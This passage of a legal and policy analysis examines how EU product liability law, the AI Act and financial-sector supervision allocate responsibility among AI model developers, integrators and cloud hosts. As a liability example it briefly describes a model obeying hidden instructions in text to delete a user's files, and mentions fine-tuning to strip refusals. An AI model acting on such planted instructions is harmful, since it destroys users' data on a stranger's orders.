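The Directive treats software as a product however customers obtain it. Its recitals specifically include cloud software and software as a service (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, pre-publication version). An e-mail assistant that runs only in a browser is therefore a product under this Directive, but usually not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

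The integrator is the assistant's manufacturer and is liable for defective components as well as for its own work. The developer is also liable if its model is the defective component. A model probably counts as a component, because a component can be any intangible item, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This is probably true even though the developer might object that the recitals name "AI systems" as software, while the European Commission says that a model becomes a system only with further parts, such as a user interface.

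If a developer is based outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, though a court would have to decide whether that representative qualifies under the Directive.

The cloud host's position is less clear. If the integrator agreed to use the host's service and the assistant cannot work without it, the host may count as the maker of a component. If the host only resells the developer's model, it may be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

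When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If a small integrator goes bankrupt, the developer may still be able to pay. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. No contract can limit the injured person's claim.

#### Which losses count

Only people can claim, so an integrator that loses customers because of a bad model update has to rely on its contract. People can claim for

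- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and
- the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

The Directive does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Customers in the earlier example of the bank's assistant could not use the Directive to claim for their leaked statements, though data protection law might help them. If an e-mail assistant deleted someone's family photos, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, but would have no material loss if a free backup existed.

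#### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under this test, a model could be defective if it lets strangers delete a user's files, but not merely because it writes dull replies. If a vulnerability makes the product defective, an attacker's role in exploiting it does not reduce the company's liability.

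Courts must consider the uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, including some misuse. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat window saying the assistant may make mistakes would not protect the integrator. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, which clearly covers developers of general-purpose models.

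Liability is less clear for a harmful answer than for a harmful action. If a pharmacy's AI assistant recommends a fatal dose, the pharmacy or the developer could argue that the answer was information, which the Directive's recitals say is not a product. The patient's family could reply that the defective product was the software that produced the answer. The family seems to have the better argument, because the Directive expressly covers harm that software causes when it runs, but a court could disagree.

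#### Proving it without access to the model

The person who sues has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This would often be impossible for someone who cannot inspect the model, so the Directive makes proof easier in several ways. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

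The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it too hard for the claimant to prove but the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and exempt the claimant from explaining how the AI system works.

These rules could be hard on integrators. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, but it also has to rebut the court's presumption. If an injured person sues the integrator alone, the integrator may have to show that a model it could never inspect was safe. Without the developer's test results and records, it would probably lose and then have to sue the developer to recover the money. Integrators therefore have good reason to insist on a contract that gives them this evidence after an accident.

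#### The developer's defences

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. A developer could use this defence if its model worked as expected but the integrator had let the assistant delete files without asking. The developer could not easily use the defence if the model itself followed instructions from strangers. In many cases, both companies will have contributed to the defect, and a court would have to decide whether it was "attributable" to the integrator's design.

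A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while it controlled the product. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot use this defence if it did not test for a known problem, such as hidden instructions in text. The defence might cover a completely new kind of behaviour, though countries may remove the defence for certain products.

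Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the product went on sale. They cannot do so if the defect came from software, an update or a missing security update that was within their control. A component counts as within the integrator's control if the integrator authorised its supply. An integrator that agreed to automatic model updates could therefore be liable for a change the developer made without notice.

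The table applies these rules to the three faults, assuming that each one destroys a user's private photos.

| Fault | Integrator | Developer | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys hidden instructions to delete files | Liable | Probably liable | Probably not |
| Integrator lets the assistant delete files without asking | Liable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Attackers break into the host and wipe stored files | Liable if the host's service is part of the product and was defective | Probably not | Possibly liable |

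The injured person does not have to work out who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and in every row the integrator is the easiest company to sue. The Directive leaves the companies to shift the cost among themselves afterwards, which works less well when the integrator is small. It expressly lets a manufacturer waive its claim against the maker of a software component if that maker is a micro or small enterprise. National law would determine whether a frontier developer could obtain the same waiver through its standard terms. If it could, a start-up might have to pay for harm caused by a flaw in a much larger company's model.

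### When an integrator becomes the model's provider

An integrator can also change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it. The EU AI Act gives the duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", which is normally the developer. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

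As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. An integrator that fine-tuned it with 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that amount and remain an ordinary integrator. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify at present and says it may change its approach later.

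Developers often keep secret how many operations they used to train a model. If the integrator cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. If a model took 10²⁷ operations to train, an integrator that knew this could use up to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations to modify it before becoming the provider. An integrator that could not know or estimate the figure would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a hundredth of that amount. Publishing the training figure therefore gives integrators more freedom to modify the model.

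Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. An integrator could use a short, cheap training run to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and the result might be riskier than a model trained for months on legal documents. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the short run had significantly changed the systemic risk, but an integrator that looked only at the figure would not expect this.

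The Commission applies a simpler rule to the original developer: all versions built from the same large initial training run count as one model, even if the developer sells a later version under a new name. A new release can therefore benefit from the transition period for models that were on the market before August 2025.

#### A different test for liability

Under the Product Liability Directive, if product safety law does not set a test, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and also makes the product riskier or creates a new hazard. An integrator that turned a general model into a medical adviser might meet this test with very little training, because the directive has no compute threshold. The integrator could then be liable as the manufacturer of the modified model, while the developer remained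 the model's provider under the AI Act.

That applies only if the modification was outside the original manufacturer's control. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a paid service has presumably agreed to its customers' modifications, so it may remain liable alongside them. It is less clear whether an open licence for downloaded weights amounts to consent. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it, but a licence that expressly allows changes goes further.

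#### Open-weight models

The AI Act can apply to a model released for free, because a free release can still count as placing the model on the market. The developer may be exempt from some duties, such as documentation. The Act does not cover models developed and used only for scientific research.

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds such a model into a product it sells, someone injured by the product can sue the integrator but not the model's developer. An integrator that replaces a rented model with a free one may therefore save on fees but lose the only other company that could have shared the liability. The exemption may not cover a developer that releases weights to attract customers to its paid service, because that looks like commercial activity.

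### Supervising the suppliers of a whole sector

Lawsuits compensate people after they are harmed. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK also supervise some technology suppliers before any harm occurs, because one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once.

#### The European Union

Under DORA, the EU's security law for financial firms, three supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how many financial firms rely on the supplier, how easily those firms could replace it and what would happen if it failed. They based their first list initially on the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

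The authorities can inspect a designated supplier, recommend changes and demand a plan for correcting problems. If serious problems persist, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the service, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. That would also hurt the firms, so regulators would presumably do this only as a last resort.

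The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI. Google and Microsoft, which also develop models, are on it through subsidiaries that sell cloud services, as is Amazon. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that on 2 December 2026 the official in charge of this supervision said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. He also said they were interested in joining. One possible reason is that approval from a single regulator could save them from answering the same questions from hundreds of banks.

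For now, regulators influence AI developers through the developers' customers. In July 2026 the three authorities explained how they expected financial firms to manage the risks of frontier AI. The statement puts no new legal duties on developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, but banks will probably include the expectations in their contracts.

#### The United Kingdom

The British Treasury designates suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury has since added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. None of the nine is mainly an AI developer.

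Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also communicate openly and promptly with regulators and the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. This is much closer to a duty to notify downstream companies than anything in the frontier AI laws. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

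Whether a bank benefits from these regimes depends on how it gets its model. If its assistant uses a model through Amazon's cloud, regulators in both the EU and the UK supervise Amazon, although they may not treat the model as one of its critical services. If the bank calls Anthropic's own API, neither regime covers Anthropic directly. Neither regime gives any rights to integrators outside finance.

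The British government has proposed going further, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece that criticises the plan. In October 2026 the government introduced an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could bring a developer under supervision as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. The amendment could let the government inspect developers anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith says it could even cover the developer of an open-weight model, who might not know that the energy company exists.

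### Arguments for duties on developers

#### Many products depend on few suppliers

If thousands of products use the same model, one failure can affect them all. Each integrator considers only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security, so together they may spend too little on a risk they share. The developer is better placed to address that risk.

Regulators have accepted this argument for cloud services. In October 2025, an outage at one supplier affected many British financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In autumn 2026, a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* says that about 29% of the 3,383 major technology incidents at EU financial firms in 2025 began with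 outside suppliers, although two-thirds of all major incidents caused little or no disruption. The 29% figure does not separate AI suppliers from others.

Operating systems also come from a few companies, but a computer normally keeps working when the maker of its operating system has an outage, whereas a rented model stops immediately when its developer has one. In this respect, a frontier developer is more like a cloud provider than an operating system maker, which strengthens the case for supervision.

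Duties on the developer cannot remove every risk of depending on its model. Better security at Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 available when the US government's order led the company to switch it off. British politicians have the same worry about cloud services. The chair of a parliamentary committee estimated that Amazon and Microsoft supply up to 80% of the cloud services the British government buys, and warned that an American president could switch off critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians*, 2026). An integrator's only protection is to prepare an alternative, which no one else can do for it.

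#### Integrators cannot inspect the model

An integrator cannot repair a component that it cannot open, just as a shop cannot repair the closed operating system on its tills and a company cannot repair somebody else's data centre where it stores its records. These customers expect their suppliers to find and repair faults. Cloud providers usually describe this as a division of responsibility in which the provider secures its servers and the customer secures what it puts on them.

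The comparison is less exact for models, because even the developer often cannot trace a flaw to its cause. But the developer can run large tests, compare complaints from many customers and retrain the model, and an integrator renting the model can do none of these. This is a strong reason to require developers to investigate flaws, repair them where possible and warn their customers, but a weaker reason to make them liable for every harmful answer.

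### Arguments against broad duties

#### Developers cannot foresee every use

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test it for every product, because the same model can write poems, check contracts or advise patients. Operating system makers have the same difficulty, since their software may run video games or hospital systems. They still fix security holes, because a hole that lets intruders in is a problem for both uses, but they do not take responsibility for whether the hospital's own software calculates the right dose.

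The same division would work for many problems with models. A developer can protect its servers, fix a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions and announce changes without knowing what its customers have built. Responsibility for bad medical advice is harder to assign, because the model produces the answer but the integrator chose to offer it to patients. The integrator should test the product for that purpose, and the developer should have to disclose any relevant weakness it knows about. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals would have little basis for claiming that medical use was unforeseeable.

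#### Duties cost money and time

Developers would pass on much of the cost of new duties to integrators, and might release models later in places with stricter rules. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She argues that delays also harm security, because British companies need the newest models to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

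These figures show that developers treat the three markets differently, but not how much of the difference comes from regulation or which rules caused it. Even in the EU, about nine out of ten releases were not affected. Which models arrived late also matters more than how many were affected, since a month without the best tool for finding vulnerabilities could do more harm than never getting a minor update.

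Financial regulators limit the cost of cloud supervision by designating very few companies and overseeing only the services that matter to the whole sector. A similar rule for models could cover the few developers with the most integrators. Makers of operating systems spread the cost of security updates across millions of customers, and large model developers could do the same.

Duties might also have economic benefits if they made customers more willing to use AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes this view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which names inadequate liability and redress as one of ten gaps in British safeguards and proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee also wants clear liability rules and a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI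 Safety and Security*. Small businesses would plausibly adopt AI more readily if they knew who would pay when it failed, but this is a prediction.

#### Small and open-weight developers

A rule that OpenAI could easily follow might ruin a company with ten employees. Legislators can set size thresholds, as the American state laws do, or write special rules, such as the Directive's waiver for small software makers. But a small developer's model can run inside many products, so a threshold based on the number of people affected might be fairer than one based on revenue.

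Open-weight developers object that they cannot control what others do with their models. Free operating systems such as Linux suggest a partial solution. Volunteers and companies write the code together, and businesses that want guaranteed repairs pay a company to provide them. That company can then take on the duty to make repairs, so volunteers can keep giving their work away. A host that sells access to an open-weight model could take on a similar role.

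Exempting open-weight developers could also push some integrators towards free models whose developers owed them nothing, if duties made rented models more expensive. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. For these models, duties on the developer make most sense before release, while it can still test the weights, correct them or decide not to publish them. Once people have downloaded copies, the companies that host or sell products built on them are usually the only ones that can still prevent harm.
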